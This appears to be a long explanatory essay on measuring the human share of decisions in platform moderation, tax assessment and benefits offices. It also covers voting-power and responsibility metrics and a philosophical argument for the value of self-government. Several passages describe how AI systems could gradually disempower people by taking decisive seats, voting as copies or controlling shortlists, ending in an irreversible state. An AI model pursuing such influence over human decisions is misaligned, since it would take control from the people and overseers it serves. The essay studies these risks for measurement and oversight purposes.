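X reported 20.9 million such actions and submitted none of them to the database. X also sent almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and TikTok sent nothing on 36 days. A chart of the human share by date of submission could therefore show a large change caused only by the arrival of a backlog.

The database is still useful as a record of what platforms report. TikTok, for example, says that software alone makes nine in ten of the moderation decisions it files. But the data don't support ranking platforms by human involvement, which would put X near the top.

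### Tax assessments

Decisions are easier to count in tax offices, because the cases are similar and each notice is clearly one decision. German tax offices use the *Autofallquote*, the share of returns assessed by machine. In *Dauer der Bearbeitung von Ertragsteuererklärungen in Niedersachsen* (Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2024), Lower Saxony's finance ministry defines it as covering returns that software processes without appreciable work by staff and that end in a machine-issued notice. A return could therefore count as automated even if staff did a little work on it.

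The system came from a bill to modernise tax assessment. The Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, described a plan in which staff would deal only with risky cases and machines would assess the rest. The Lower Saxony ministry explained that software sorts the returns using risk filters, which each state sets within a nationally agreed range. A state could therefore raise its share of returns assessed by machine by loosening its filters, even if its taxpayers and software stayed the same.

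*Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*, the Thuringian finance ministry's annual account of its tax offices, reports that machines alone assessed 202,156 employees' returns in 2025, or about 38%. They also assessed 31,230 returns, or 12%, in the general category, which includes the self-employed, farmers and landlords. Dividing by the ministry's published totals gives 37% and 11%, so it seems to have used slightly different denominators. The rate for both groups together is about 28%.

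An official did something on the remaining 72% of returns, but this is again an upper limit on the human share. The ministry says one aim of the system is to restrict staff to spot checks of particular points. An official who queries a home-office deduction has judged that deduction, but software may have settled everything else on the return. The ministry gives no breakdown by money either. Machines probably handle the simpler returns, which would make the human share by tax assessed higher than 72%, but this is a guess.

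Human judgment can also affect a tax return a year before it is processed. In Rhineland-Palatinate, officials use what they know of the taxpayer to sort cases into three risk classes, which guide how closely the office checks the next return, according to the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's audit of the practice, *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021). They do this partly to make full automation easier. By the test in the previous section, the official made a decision about scrutiny, but software decided the tax if no official handled the next return.

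A national series is difficult to assemble from this. The federal government told parliament that income tax assessments rose from 28.5 million in 2017 to 32.3 million in 2023 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Leitungsfähigkeit der Finanz- und Steuerverwaltungen*, 2024), so each percentage point of automation now represents over 300,000 notices a year. It publishes only national totals for these caseloads because it needs the states' consent to release state figures. Lower Saxony said in 2024 that its automation rate was at the national average.

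In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Digitale Finanzämter im gesamten Bundesgebiet*, from about 2020, the members of parliament asking the questions wrote that a pilot tax office in the Saarland could process roughly 20% to 30% of cases automatically. That figure and Thuringia's 38% don't establish a trend, because the Saarland figure describes what one office could do with its cases, while Thuringia's describes what a different state did with employees' returns five years later.

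When asked about automatic assessments in 2023, the Austrian government replied that no tax notice goes out until an official releases it, so "automatic" assessment in that sense doesn't exist (Österreichisches Parlament). This holds even for employees who never filed a return. Austria's human share is therefore 100% by the approval test but unknown by the test used here, since an official may spend an hour on a return before releasing it or no time at all. The government's answer doesn't show that Austrian officials decide more than Thuringian officials do.

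In 2020 the Swedish National Audit Office examined automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax for individuals and permits to learn to drive. It concluded that automation was efficient but that the agencies' checks and follow-up were inadequate. An audit can look at a service much more closely than an annual statistic does, but this one covered only a few services at one time, so it can't show whether the human share of decisions across Swedish government has fallen since. To measure that, the same agencies would have to count the same decisions again.

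### Registers and inventories of systems

Several governments publish lists of the software they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public algorithm registers in 2020, and the Netherlands later built a national one. US federal agencies list their uses of AI under a 2020 executive order. A typical entry names the system, the agency and the purpose.

These lists count systems, not decisions. One entry may be a chatbot that helps ten employees write emails, and the next may be a model that scores every claim in the country. If a city's register grows from 20 entries to 40, the city may have automated more decisions, or it may have started listing software it already used. Replacing five old systems with one that automates more decisions would make the list shorter.

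AI inventories can also be incomplete. They may leave out fixed formulas, such as the averaging rule behind Robodebt, and the US inventory excludes national security systems.

Registers would be far more useful if they also listed how many decisions each system contributes to per year and how many of those a person considered. They would still omit decisions that involve no software, which belong in the denominator. Researchers can already use registers to find where to start counting. If the benefits office lists a renewal system, for example, they can ask for its logs.

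### Indicators of gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious set of indicators, with some for each of three areas: economies, states and cultures. It argues that all three have served human interests partly because they depended on human work and thought, and that people could gradually lose influence over them as AI replaces that work and thought.

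| Proposed indicator | What exists |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Long-running official statistics |
| AI's share of GDP, apart from labour and capital | Not a category in standard national accounts |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | No official series |
| AI spending without supervision | No official series |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Industry statistics, if someone defines the two groups |
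| Widely consumed content made by humans and by AI | Partial estimates for some kinds of text |
| Human relationships with AI | Surveys |
| Complexity of legislation | Researchers can calculate it from published laws |
| AI in legal processes, policymaking and security | Registers of systems, with little on security |
| Effectiveness of voting and other democratic mechanisms | Older indices of democracy, which don't isolate AI |

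Labour's share is the best measured of these indicators, and Kulveit and colleagues note that it has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. Among the newer indicators, researchers have made the most progress on content. For instance, Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models had produced or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. This estimate is useful, but few people read press releases, and Kulveit and colleagues asked about content that many people consume.

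Most of the measures on the list aren't about decisions. Labour share, for example, could stay high in a country where software set welfare policy and be low in one where citizens voted on everything. Legislative complexity, proposed as a proxy for whether humans can understand the law, is an even weaker measure, because people wrote incomprehensible tax codes long before AI, and a language model might well write a clearer one.

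The fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI is the only true measure of the human share on the list, and it would be valuable to have. Collecting it would require the same three choices as in the benefits office. An acquisition might count as one decision or several hundred. "Major" could mean above a certain sum, or affecting a certain number of jobs. Board minutes record who approved a deal but seldom who found the target, wrote the case for it or discarded the alternatives. Researchers could ask a random sample of firms about their last ten decisions above a fixed sum, including whether anyone considered rejecting the software's proposal, but firms would have good commercial reasons not to answer.

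Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how change in one domain spreads to others, for example by measuring how much AI takes part in lobbying and financial regulation. They concede that many of these systems have no external reference point for how well they serve people. They also list as an open research question how to tell software that helps people from software that displaces their influence, which a falling human share of decisions doesn't answer. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

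### Why there is no figure for a whole society

Nobody has a list of all the collective decisions in a country. Companies, unions, churches and clubs make many of them in private, and even governments don't count most of their own. Even if somebody compiled the list, the share of decisions attributed to humans would depend almost entirely on how much weight they gave each decision.

If every decision counted equally, the autonomy of a whole society would depend mainly on how online shops manage their listings. Platforms marked 43% of the 3.8 billion moderation decisions in the EU database as fully automated. Adding all 32.3 million German income tax assessments from 2023, and assuming that officials made every one by hand, would lower the automated share only to 42.6%. A few hundred acts of parliament would make no visible difference. The moderation data cover the EU for half a year and the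 tax data cover Germany for a full year, but correcting for this would barely change the result.

Weighting by money would produce the opposite distortion. A central bank's decision on interest rates affects almost every loan and wage in the economy, so a handful of meetings could outweigh all the product listings in Europe, and the human share would be close to 100%. There is no neutral way to weigh a mortgage payment against a deleted post or a prison sentence, and people who disagree about what matters will reasonably choose different weights.

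Unsourced percentages online for "society" or "all decisions" are not credible. Even sourced figures are often less informative than they seem. In 2024, the consultancy Gartner predicted that AI agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028. The widely quoted version of this forecast doesn't define "work decision", so it will be hard to tell in 2028 whether it came true.

Narrower figures can still be informative. For example, a tax authority could use the same definitions each year to report how many returns software settled alone, how much tax those returns involved, and how many of the refusals a person considered.

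## Measuring how much influence humans have inside a decision

The human share counts each decision as either human or automated, so it can stay the same while people lose influence within the decisions. Suppose five people sit on a panel that hears appeals over denied rent assistance, and three votes settle a case. If an AI system takes over one seat, and a second seat a year later, people still take part in every decision but have less influence over it.

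*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, to track this kind of loss. It starts from decisive coalitions, which are sets of participants who can settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. On the panel, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four are also decisive, but not minimal, because the other three would still be decisive if one left.

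The RAND paper proposes three metrics: how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. It also describes three ways AI can reduce human agency. An institution can remove humans from a decision, give AI systems a deciding role in it, or let AI systems control the agenda, meaning which options reach the people who choose. RAND's published summary gives no formulas for the metrics, but a small panel is enough to show what they can detect.

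### Who can settle a vote

The panel has ten minimal coalitions, whoever holds the seats. The table shows who belongs to them as AI systems take over.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The third AI seat matters most. With two seats, the AI systems can't settle a case unless at least one human agrees with them. With three, they can settle a case alone, and the humans can't settle one without at least one AI system. An average would hide this change, because nine of the ten minimal coalitions still include a human, and the average human membership of a coalition falls only from 60% to 40%. Anyone using the composition metric should therefore check whether any minimal coalition has no humans.

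The size metric does not detect the change, since the minimal coalitions have three members in every row. It would detect a cut in the number of people deciding. If the office shrank an all-human panel from five members to three, two votes would settle a case instead of three, though all the deciders would still be human.

A bigger difficulty is that calculating the metrics requires a list of who can really settle the outcome, and software seldom has a formal vote. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes AIs that "effectively become members of the deciding groups". Whether an AI has become a member in this sense depends on its real authority, which the group's formal rules don't show. If a panel member always votes the way her software suggests, an analyst who records her seat as human makes an error that later calculations can't correct.

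### Copies that vote together

The table also treats the AI systems as independent. Copies of one model that receive the same file are likely to vote the same way, which makes them more powerful than separate voters. The Shapley–Shubik index, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, can measure this added power. It is calculated by having voters join a coalition one at a time. The voter who first gives the coalition enough votes to win is pivotal, and each voter's index is the fraction of all possible orderings in which that voter is pivotal.

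If all five members vote independently, each has 20% of the power, so two AI systems have 40% between them. If the two are copies that always vote together, they act as a single voter with two votes, alongside three humans with one vote each. There are now four voters and 4! = 24 orderings:

- If the copies come first, they have only two votes and are not pivotal.
- If they come second, they raise the total from one vote to three and are pivotal.
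- If they come third, they raise it from two votes to four and are pivotal.
- If they come last, the three humans have already won.

The copies are pivotal in 12 of the 24 orderings, so they have 50% of the power and each human has about 17%. If each human were equally likely to vote either way, the copies would be on the winning side in seven out of eight cases, because only a unanimous human vote can defeat them. Three copies win whatever the humans do, so they have 100% of the power, compared with 60% for three AI systems that vote independently.

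The same calculation applies to humans who defer. If one of the three humans always votes with the two copies, the three form a bloc that settles every case, even though humans hold most of the seats. An office could look for such blocs by checking how often members vote alike, but this isn't conclusive, because members who judge well on their own will also agree on easy cases.

Another limit of the index is that it treats every ordering of voters as equally likely, so it reflects the voting rule but not the voters' opinions. A voter may have 20% of the power by this measure and still never affect a result, because the other four voters always agree.

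### The end state

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Three copies of one AI system on the panel would meet this condition, because no group could win without them. Three independent AI systems would not, because they would need a human whenever they disagreed. Moon and Boudreaux treat the end state as irreversible, partly because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back.

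The condition doesn't refer to AI. A jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, all 12 jurors, and it is decisive for every verdict. A monarch who decides everything is a minimal coalition of one. Neither has lost any decisions to software, although the monarch's subjects have no influence. A jury settles only verdicts, but a single coalition that settled everything in a society would be worrying whoever belonged to it. Whether humans have lost control to AI depends on who the members are. Even one human member would keep a veto, because a sole minimal coalition can't act without all its members.

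### What happens before the vote

Now suppose that all five panel members are human again and are choosing which of ten homeless families gets a vacant flat. Software narrows the ten families to two, and the panel votes between them. Every minimal coalition is made up only of humans, and humans have 100% of the voting power, yet they never consider the other eight families.

Whoever draws up this shortlist can have great influence over who gets the flat. Suppose the panel's majority preferences consistently rank the ten families from first to tenth. A shortlist of the ninth and tenth families gives the flat to the ninth. Whoever controls the shortlist can secure the flat for any family but the last, by pairing that family with a lower-ranked one, even though the panel votes freely each time.

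A crude way to measure the software's contribution is to count halvings. Getting from ten options to one takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, halvings. The software does 2.3 of them and the panel does one, which gives the software about 70% of the narrowing. This figure overstates the software's influence if eight of the families were plainly ineligible, since any clerk would have removed them. It understates that influence if the software pairs a strong candidate with a hopeless one, since the panel's vote is then a formality.

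The office would learn more from an experiment than from this arithmetic. For a random sample of flats, the office could give the panel all ten files and check how often the family the panel chooses was on the software's shortlist. A shortlist drawn at random would include that family 20% of the time. If the software's shortlist includes it 95% of the time, the software is mostly saving the panel work, but if the figure is 50%, the software is changing many of the results.

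Reading ten files instead of two takes about five times as long, so a quicker version would add one family, picked at random from those the software rejected, to each shortlist without telling the panel which one it is. If the added family wins about a third of the time, the software is no better than chance at finding the families the panel would prefer.

Neither experiment can reveal an option that was never among the ten, such as converting an empty office into two more flats. Boudreaux told RAND that agenda control is the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people don't know about the options an AI leaves out. A human official who draws up shortlists has the same power over the panel, but then a person makes the first cut. By the working test, choosing the shortlist and choosing the winner are separate decisions, so software has made one of the two here.

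### How much of the outcome comes from the human

Most decisions in a benefits office involve one clerk and one recommendation, and a voting index can't say much about them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure that fits this case better. They define the human's causal responsibility as the share of the variation in outcomes that the software's output leaves unexplained:

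$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

Here $Z$ is the outcome and $Y$ is the software's recommendation. $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the outcome, a standard measure of how uncertain it is:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

$H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the recommendation is known. The human's responsibility is 0 if the recommendation always predicts the outcome, and 1 if knowing it does not reduce that uncertainty at all.

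Suppose the software recommends refusing half of all claims, and the clerk overrides refusals and approvals equally often. The measure then depends only on her override rate.

| Override rate | Human responsibility |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% |

The last two rows follow from the definition, though they look strange. A clerk who decides by tossing a coin overrides half the recommendations and gets full responsibility, because the software has no effect on her decisions. The measure assigns no responsibility to a clerk who always does the opposite of what the software recommends, since anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her decision. It therefore captures independence from the software, whether that comes from good judgment, prejudice or chance.

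Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while an operator makes the final decision. They assume that the operator is rational, knows how accurate the software is and has some independent information. They then compare the software's sensitivity with the operator's, where sensitivity is the standard statistical measure of how well each can tell targets from non-targets. When the software's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, her responsibility falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times hers, her responsibility is close to zero. If the two are equally sensitive, her responsibility is 40% to 60% when both are good and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because she has little reason to rely on poor software.

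The operator in this model follows the software because that is the best way to get the right answer, not because she is lazy or overworked. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading and may expose people to blame for outcomes they hardly influenced.

The operator's influence recovers if she and the software's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. When the software is three times as sensitive as she is, her responsibility is under 10% if she and the designers set similar thresholds for how much evidence is needed before acting. It rises to between 40% and 50% if their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. A clerk might think it far worse to leave a family without rent money than to overpay one. She would then have good reason to overrule software that weighs the two mistakes equally, even if it predicts errors much better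 than she does.

In the model, it makes no difference whether the operator must approve each action or only has a chance to veto it, because the same information reaches her either way. This result is less convincing because the model ignores time, and a clerk with 200 files may never reach the one she would have vetoed. The model also assumes that the people and the software don't change, so one would have to recalculate the measure at intervals to represent a clerk who gradually stops checking.

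The measure predicts behaviour in the laboratory. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, gave people a classification task with automated aids of varying quality. The measure's predictions correlated strongly with the responsibility people took and with how much they thought they had contributed. The exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better aid. They relied on the aid too little and so had more influence than was good for their results, which shows that a higher score isn't always an improvement. Two experiments with a simple task can't settle how officials behave.

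The measure also averages over many cases, so it can't be used to find how much one person contributed to one decision. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure that can, $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would have made the person's action pivotal. Each member of the majority scores 1 after a 3–2 vote on the panel. After a 5–0 vote, each member scores 1/3, because two others would have had to switch for that member's vote to be pivotal.

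Tibebu and Shemtaga approach the question from the other side and measure how independent an AI agent is of its supervisor. One component, which they call epistemic autonomy, is

$$\alpha^E = 1 - \frac{I(B_a; B_h)}{H(B_a)}$$

where $B_a$ stands for the agent's beliefs, $B_h$ for the supervisor's, and $I$ for the information the two share. They interpret a score of zero as meaning that human input fully determines what the agent believes. But shared information has no direction, so a supervisor who believes everything the agent tells her would also produce a zero. Another component is the probability that the agent does something its supervisor wouldn't approve. The default standard for approval is lenient: if there are only two possible actions, the agent's choice counts as approved whenever the supervisor would make it more than a quarter of the time.

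### What a low override rate means

The override rate is much easier to collect, because an office needs only the recommendation and the final decision for each file. Boudreaux told RAND that this rate is one of the trends to watch, along with how much time people have to decide and how many tasks an AI handles.

On its own it is ambiguous. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and three clerks each handle the same files:

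- Ana reads every file, agrees with the 980 correct recommendations and changes the 20 wrong ones.
- Ben reads nothing. He changes 20 recommendations because those claimants happened to telephone, which has nothing to do with whether the software was right.
- Carla also reads nothing and changes nothing. She has studied the software's record, knows it is right 98% of the time, and knows that she is right about 90% of the time.

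Ana and Ben both have an override rate of 2%. Ana corrects all 20 of the software's mistakes, leaving none. Ben corrects, on average, fewer than one of them and wrongly changes nearly 20 correct recommendations, leaving about 39 mistakes. The responsibility measure doesn't distinguish them either, because it reflects how often they differ from the software, not why they agree with it. If the software recommended refusal in half the files and their changes were evenly split between the two recommendations, both would score 14%.

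Carla has good reason to trust the software, and the office may get better decisions from her than from a clerk who interferes. But she does not exercise judgment on the cases, and by the working test the software made all 1,000 of her decisions. It would be unfair for an auditor to call her override rate a failure of diligence, but misleading to report her decisions as human.

Changes in the override rate over time are ambiguous too. If the software improves and makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 instead of 20, Ana's override rate halves even though she works just as carefully. A falling rate is worrying only if the number of mistakes hasn't fallen with it. An office also shouldn't set override targets for its clerks, since Ben could meet any target without opening a file.

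### Telling agreement from deference

An office can tell Ana from Ben by giving each clerk some files whose recommendations it knows are wrong, mixed in with the real ones, and counting how many each catches. Airport security already does something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

If Ana catches 18 of 20 planted errors and Ben catches one, the sample is large enough to show that Ana is better at catching errors. The test would not reliably distinguish Ana from a colleague who caught 15, because with 20 trials her true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The office should also check how often each clerk changes correct recommendations, because otherwise a clerk who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

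The planted errors should be as hard to spot as real ones. A claim from someone aged 190 is easy to spot, but real mistakes may look ordinary. Errors should also be about as rare as they are in normal work, because a clerk who finds one in every fifth file will start looking for them. At the software's real error rate of 2%, planting 20 errors takes 1,000 files, which is five mornings' work for the clerk who reviews 200 files before lunch. The office must use invented claimants or stop the letters from going out, so that nobody loses rent money because of the test.

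Planting errors works only when a decision has a right answer, and some decisions don't have one. For example, whether a family's circumstances are exceptional enough for a discretionary payment is partly a matter of values. In such cases, the office can ask the clerk to record her own judgment first, then show her the recommendation and record her final decision.

Suppose Ana and Ben do this for 1,000 files each, and this time Ben has to read them. Ana initially disagrees with the software on 25 files, and after seeing its recommendation she keeps her own view on 20. Ben initially disagrees on 400 and keeps his view on 20. Both still have an override rate of 2%, but the software changed five of Ana's decisions and 380 of Ben's. This shows how much of the final result came from Ben, but it doesn't prove he was wrong to give way, since the software may have noticed something he missed.

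Recording a judgment first also changes the behavior it measures. Green's review found that this step helps people use recommendations well, so a clerk may be more independent during the test than on an ordinary day. Boudreaux told RAND that he makes a habit of writing down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

A less intrusive test is to hide the recommendation on a random sample of files. If clerks refuse 30% of claims without it and 50% with it, the software is changing at least one decision in five. Clerks don't have to do anything unusual, but the office won't know which decisions changed.

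### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal coalitions | Whether AI systems can decide without humans | Deference and shortlisting |
| Shapley–Shubik index | The extra power of members who vote together | Deference that nobody has identified, and shortlisting |
| Responsibility measure | How far outcomes depart from what the software's output predicts | Whether the departures reflect good judgment, and any agreement reached independently |
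| Override rate | Open disagreement | Why people agree |
| Planted errors | Whether reviewers notice mistakes | Mistakes unlike the planted ones, and questions of value |
| Judgment recorded first | How often the software changes someone's mind | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Full list of options | Good options that a shortlist left out | Options that nobody proposed |

The measures also differ greatly in the effort they take. Someone can work out the coalitions from a panel's rules in an afternoon and calculate the override rate from existing logs. The experiments take staff time, but they are the only measures in the table that can show why a clerk agrees with her software or what a panel lost by choosing from a shortlist. An office with few resources could track its override rate and the software's error rate all year, and run a planted-error test when the two rates no longer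 rise and fall together.

Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to build evaluations that detect when AI systems reduce the number of humans in decisive coalitions, influence outcomes or shape the options people see. They also want governments to track who belongs to those coalitions over time, and to consider minimum levels of human participation where the stakes are high. In June 2026 Boudreaux said, in remarks published by RAND, that he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. No trial of these audits appears to have been published.

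Auditing each new model will be harder than testing whether it can, say, write malicious code. Ana and Ben use the same software, but she controls her decisions and he does not. An audit would therefore have to cover the people who use a model, how many files they get in a morning, and whether they see all ten families or two.

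## The argument that self-government has value beyond good decisions

People could measure exactly how much influence a country's citizens had lost to software and still not know whether the loss matters. It isn't obvious that it does if the software makes better laws than the citizens did.

In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl use a thought experiment to argue that self-government has value beyond good decisions. A reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. A country then changes its constitution to replace its legislature with the algorithm. By the working test, adopting the algorithm is a human decision and every law that follows is an automated one. The human share of legislation drops to zero, while the quality of decisions becomes as high as possible.

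The example comes from Zuehl's 2016 doctoral thesis. In steps, the argument is:

1. The algorithm's laws are perfectly just, so the change makes no law worse.
2. The country still loses something of value.
3. It doesn't lose equality, because under the algorithm all citizens are equally powerless.
4. It doesn't lose freedom from coercion, because only agents can coerce people and an algorithm isn't an agent.
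5. So it loses self-government, which must have value apart from its effects.

The fifth step is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as the list of rival explanations in steps 3 and 4. Lovett and Zuehl call it a natural hypothesis. They claim only that adopting the algorithm would sacrifice something of value, not that the country should keep its legislature. They write that there are weighty reasons to adopt the algorithm in a society as gravely unjust as ours.

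### Doubts about the intuition

Premise 2 depends on people's reaction to an imaginary case, and that reaction may not show that they value self-government. A reader who agrees to suppose that the algorithm is reliable may still distrust it, because she has never met an infallible lawmaker and has heard of confident experts who were wrong. She may then mistake her fear of bad laws for an attachment to self-government.

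Lovett and Zuehl answer that the algorithm just raises, in a high-tech form, an old complaint about government by the dead hand of the past, usually credited to Thomas Jefferson. A constitution that is very hard to amend also binds living citizens without anyone alive ruling them, and many people find that undemocratic. This case needs no deity, but old constitutions often suit new conditions badly, and the philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the dead hand is a problem, if at all, only because of its effects. The algorithm is supposed to exclude that explanation, since it responds to current conditions, but it is hard to imagine properly. Because the constitution, though realistic, doesn't isolate the value of self-government, someone unmoved by the algorithm has no need to change her mind because of the constitution.

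The words "perfectly just" are also a problem, because justice doesn't settle everything that a legislature decides. Two budgets could be equally just even if one pays for an opera house and the other for swimming pools. An algorithm that chose between them without consulting anyone might give people the one they didn't want, which would be an ordinary failure of decision quality. To keep premise 1, we have to assume that the algorithm knows what citizens want as well as what is just. We also have to assume that justice doesn't itself require citizens to have a say, because otherwise a perfectly just algorithm would have to restore the legislature. Some democrats would reject this second assumption.

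Even with these repairs, many people will probably still feel that something is missing, and a comparison with private life helps explain why. Lovett and Zuehl point out that people value choosing their own partners and careers, and not just because they choose better than anyone else would. A woman who turns down an infallible matchmaker isn't necessarily confused. But her marriage is her own business, while a law binds everyone, so the comparison shows only that it can matter who decides.

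### Equality and coercion as rival explanations

Kolodny values democracy because it prevents a social hierarchy in which some people rank above others, as in a caste system. The philosopher Daniel Viehoff values it because equal power is part of a relationship between citizens that resembles friendship. Neither can easily explain what is wrong with the algorithm, since it puts no citizen above another. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) uses the term symmetrical subjection for a condition in which nobody has legal power over another person that the other doesn't also have over them. The algorithm meets even this condition, though trivially, because no person makes laws.

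An egalitarian could reply that the deity still has power over people, since it is presumably alive and could change the algorithm. Lovett and Zuehl assume that the dead can't hold power over the living, but that excludes only the dead writers of a constitution. In any real version, the people who maintained the software and supplied its information about "current social conditions" would also have power that others lacked. Premise 3 therefore holds only if the deity has left for good and nobody controls the inputs. It would fail for any actual AI ruler with an owner, but that would be a further objection to the ruler.

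Premise 4 is weaker. Some theorists hold that the state's coercion threatens its subjects' freedom and that self-government removes the threat. Anna Stilz, for example, argues that people can stay autonomous under political power if its coercion reflects their own judgments about how they should be governed. Lovett and Zuehl object that on this view citizens would lose nothing if the algorithm governed them, because it can't coerce anyone. But the police would still arrest people who broke its laws, and bailiffs would still evict tenants. These officials are agents, and their threats would no longer reflect any citizen's judgment, so Stilz can explain the loss.

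Changing the example is one way to repair the premise. Estlund notes that when a town votes on the names of its streets and buildings, nobody gains power to coerce anybody. Suppose the flawless algorithm decided only such names. If the town would still lose something, coercion can't explain the loss. Americans have argued fiercely over buildings named after Confederates, which suggests that people care about such decisions, though those arguments are also about getting the right name.

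The argument doesn't consider other rival explanations. People who never decide anything together may become passive or ill-informed. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that deferring to a supposedly superintelligent agent would undermine the social basis of self-respect, which depends on people seeing themselves as sources of valid claims. If the damage is psychological, it is an effect of the change, so someone who cares only about effects can count it as a loss. To isolate the value of self-government, we would also have to imagine that citizens stay cheerful, curious and self-respecting under the algorithm, and it is hard to be confident in our intuitions about such a case.

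### Joint authorship

Even if nothing else explains the loss, the question remains of what is good about self-government. Lovett and Zuehl start from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that autonomous people are part authors of their own lives. Their lives come about through their own aims, which is more than being pleased with how things turned out. Some things belong to many people at once, so they can't express one person's aims, but they can express joint intentions.

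Suppose a couple wants to paint its house blue. The partners have a joint intention if they meet three conditions:

- Each aims for the two of them to paint the house blue.
- Each has a plan to do part of the work, such as the front and back or the sides, and the plans fit together.
- Each will do their part only if they expect the other to do enough to make it worthwhile.

If these attitudes lead to a blue house in the normal way, the partners are joint authors of its colour, although neither controlled it.

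Lovett and Zuehl's political example is Social Security, the American public pension system. They imagine that by 1932 many Democratic voters aimed to create it together, planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt as their part, and were disposed to do so if enough others might. If this led to his victory, large majorities in Congress and the law of 1935, then those voters jointly authored it. But the party's 1932 platform supported old-age insurance under state laws, while the 1935 law created a federal system, so voters could have shared the general aim but hardly the actual scheme. That may be enough, since the theory allows people to author the general character of a policy without its details.

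Joint authorship also requires a range of decent options that the group could have taken. The labourers who built the pyramids weren't joint authors of them, because anyone who had tried to organise an alternative would have been executed. Soldiers may share their generals' aim of liberating a country, but they can't decide together to invade a different one.

Citizens governed by the algorithm might approve of every law without having authored any of them. That would be true even if they would have voted for the same laws had they been better informed. Lovett and Zuehl dismiss such hypothetical connections when they discuss lottocracy, a system in which randomly chosen citizens serve as legislators. Those legislators influence policy, but the millions of other citizens don't, so most people would not author any laws.

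The human share of legislation is 100% under both a dictator and a chamber chosen by lottery. Joint authorship is therefore a reason for citizens to control their laws, which isn't quite the same as a reason for humans to make them. It supports social autonomy only where automation would take control from citizens who have it.

### One vote among millions

Kolodny and Viehoff both deny that having a say in a collective choice amounts to autonomy. Their reason seems to be that a voter doesn't control the result of an election the way she controls her choice of career. Lovett and Zuehl agree that no voter controls the result, but reply that a clarinettist in a jazz quartet is one of a song's authors even though she doesn't control it either.

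Lovett and Zuehl say that the degree of a person's authorship depends on how much influence the joint intention has. An intention that 100 million people share can have a great deal of influence. Each of them must have some influence too, but it can be tiny. If authorship were proportional to a person's own influence, each citizen of the United States would have almost none, because the country has over 300 million people, compared with four in a quartet.

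This reply seems to prove too much. If sharing authorship with millions doesn't dilute it, a country could let everyone vote on whom each citizen marries without harming anyone's autonomy. Lovett and Zuehl answer that people would often be outvoted. Even those who got their choice would have only a precarious success, since the vote could easily have gone the other way, whereas a person who chooses for herself is securely the author of her choice. This explains what is wrong with voting on marriages, but it also means accepting that joint authorship is a more fragile good than personal authorship. Viehoff makes the related point, which Estlund endorses, that people have an interest in shaping their common life by voting but also in being free from other voters' decisions. The algorithm would free them from those decisions, but they would still be subject to laws.

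Estlund's broader objection is that democracy doesn't keep people from being ruled against their will, because each person is subject mostly to the combined wills of others. Even if "the people" were a single agent that governed itself, that agent would be ruling each member, and no member would be self-governing as a result. Lovett and Zuehl avoid part of this objection because they too reject the idea of a collective agent, and they don't claim that democracy frees anyone from others' power. They accept that people who lose a vote don't author the result, and that a permanent minority shares in relatively little self-government. Temporary losers share in more, because they may have shaped older laws that still apply, and people who disagree over whether Britain's health service should get £190 billion or £200 billion can still be joint authors of its existence.

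Estlund also shows why the theory needs a causal requirement. Rousseau held that citizens stay free if the law follows the "general will", which is part of each person's own will. Democracy was his method for discovering that will. On his view, an oracle could in principle discover it instead, and everyone would be just as free. A deity's algorithm might be such an oracle, so anyone who thinks the algorithm would deprive citizens of something must disagree with Rousseau on this point.

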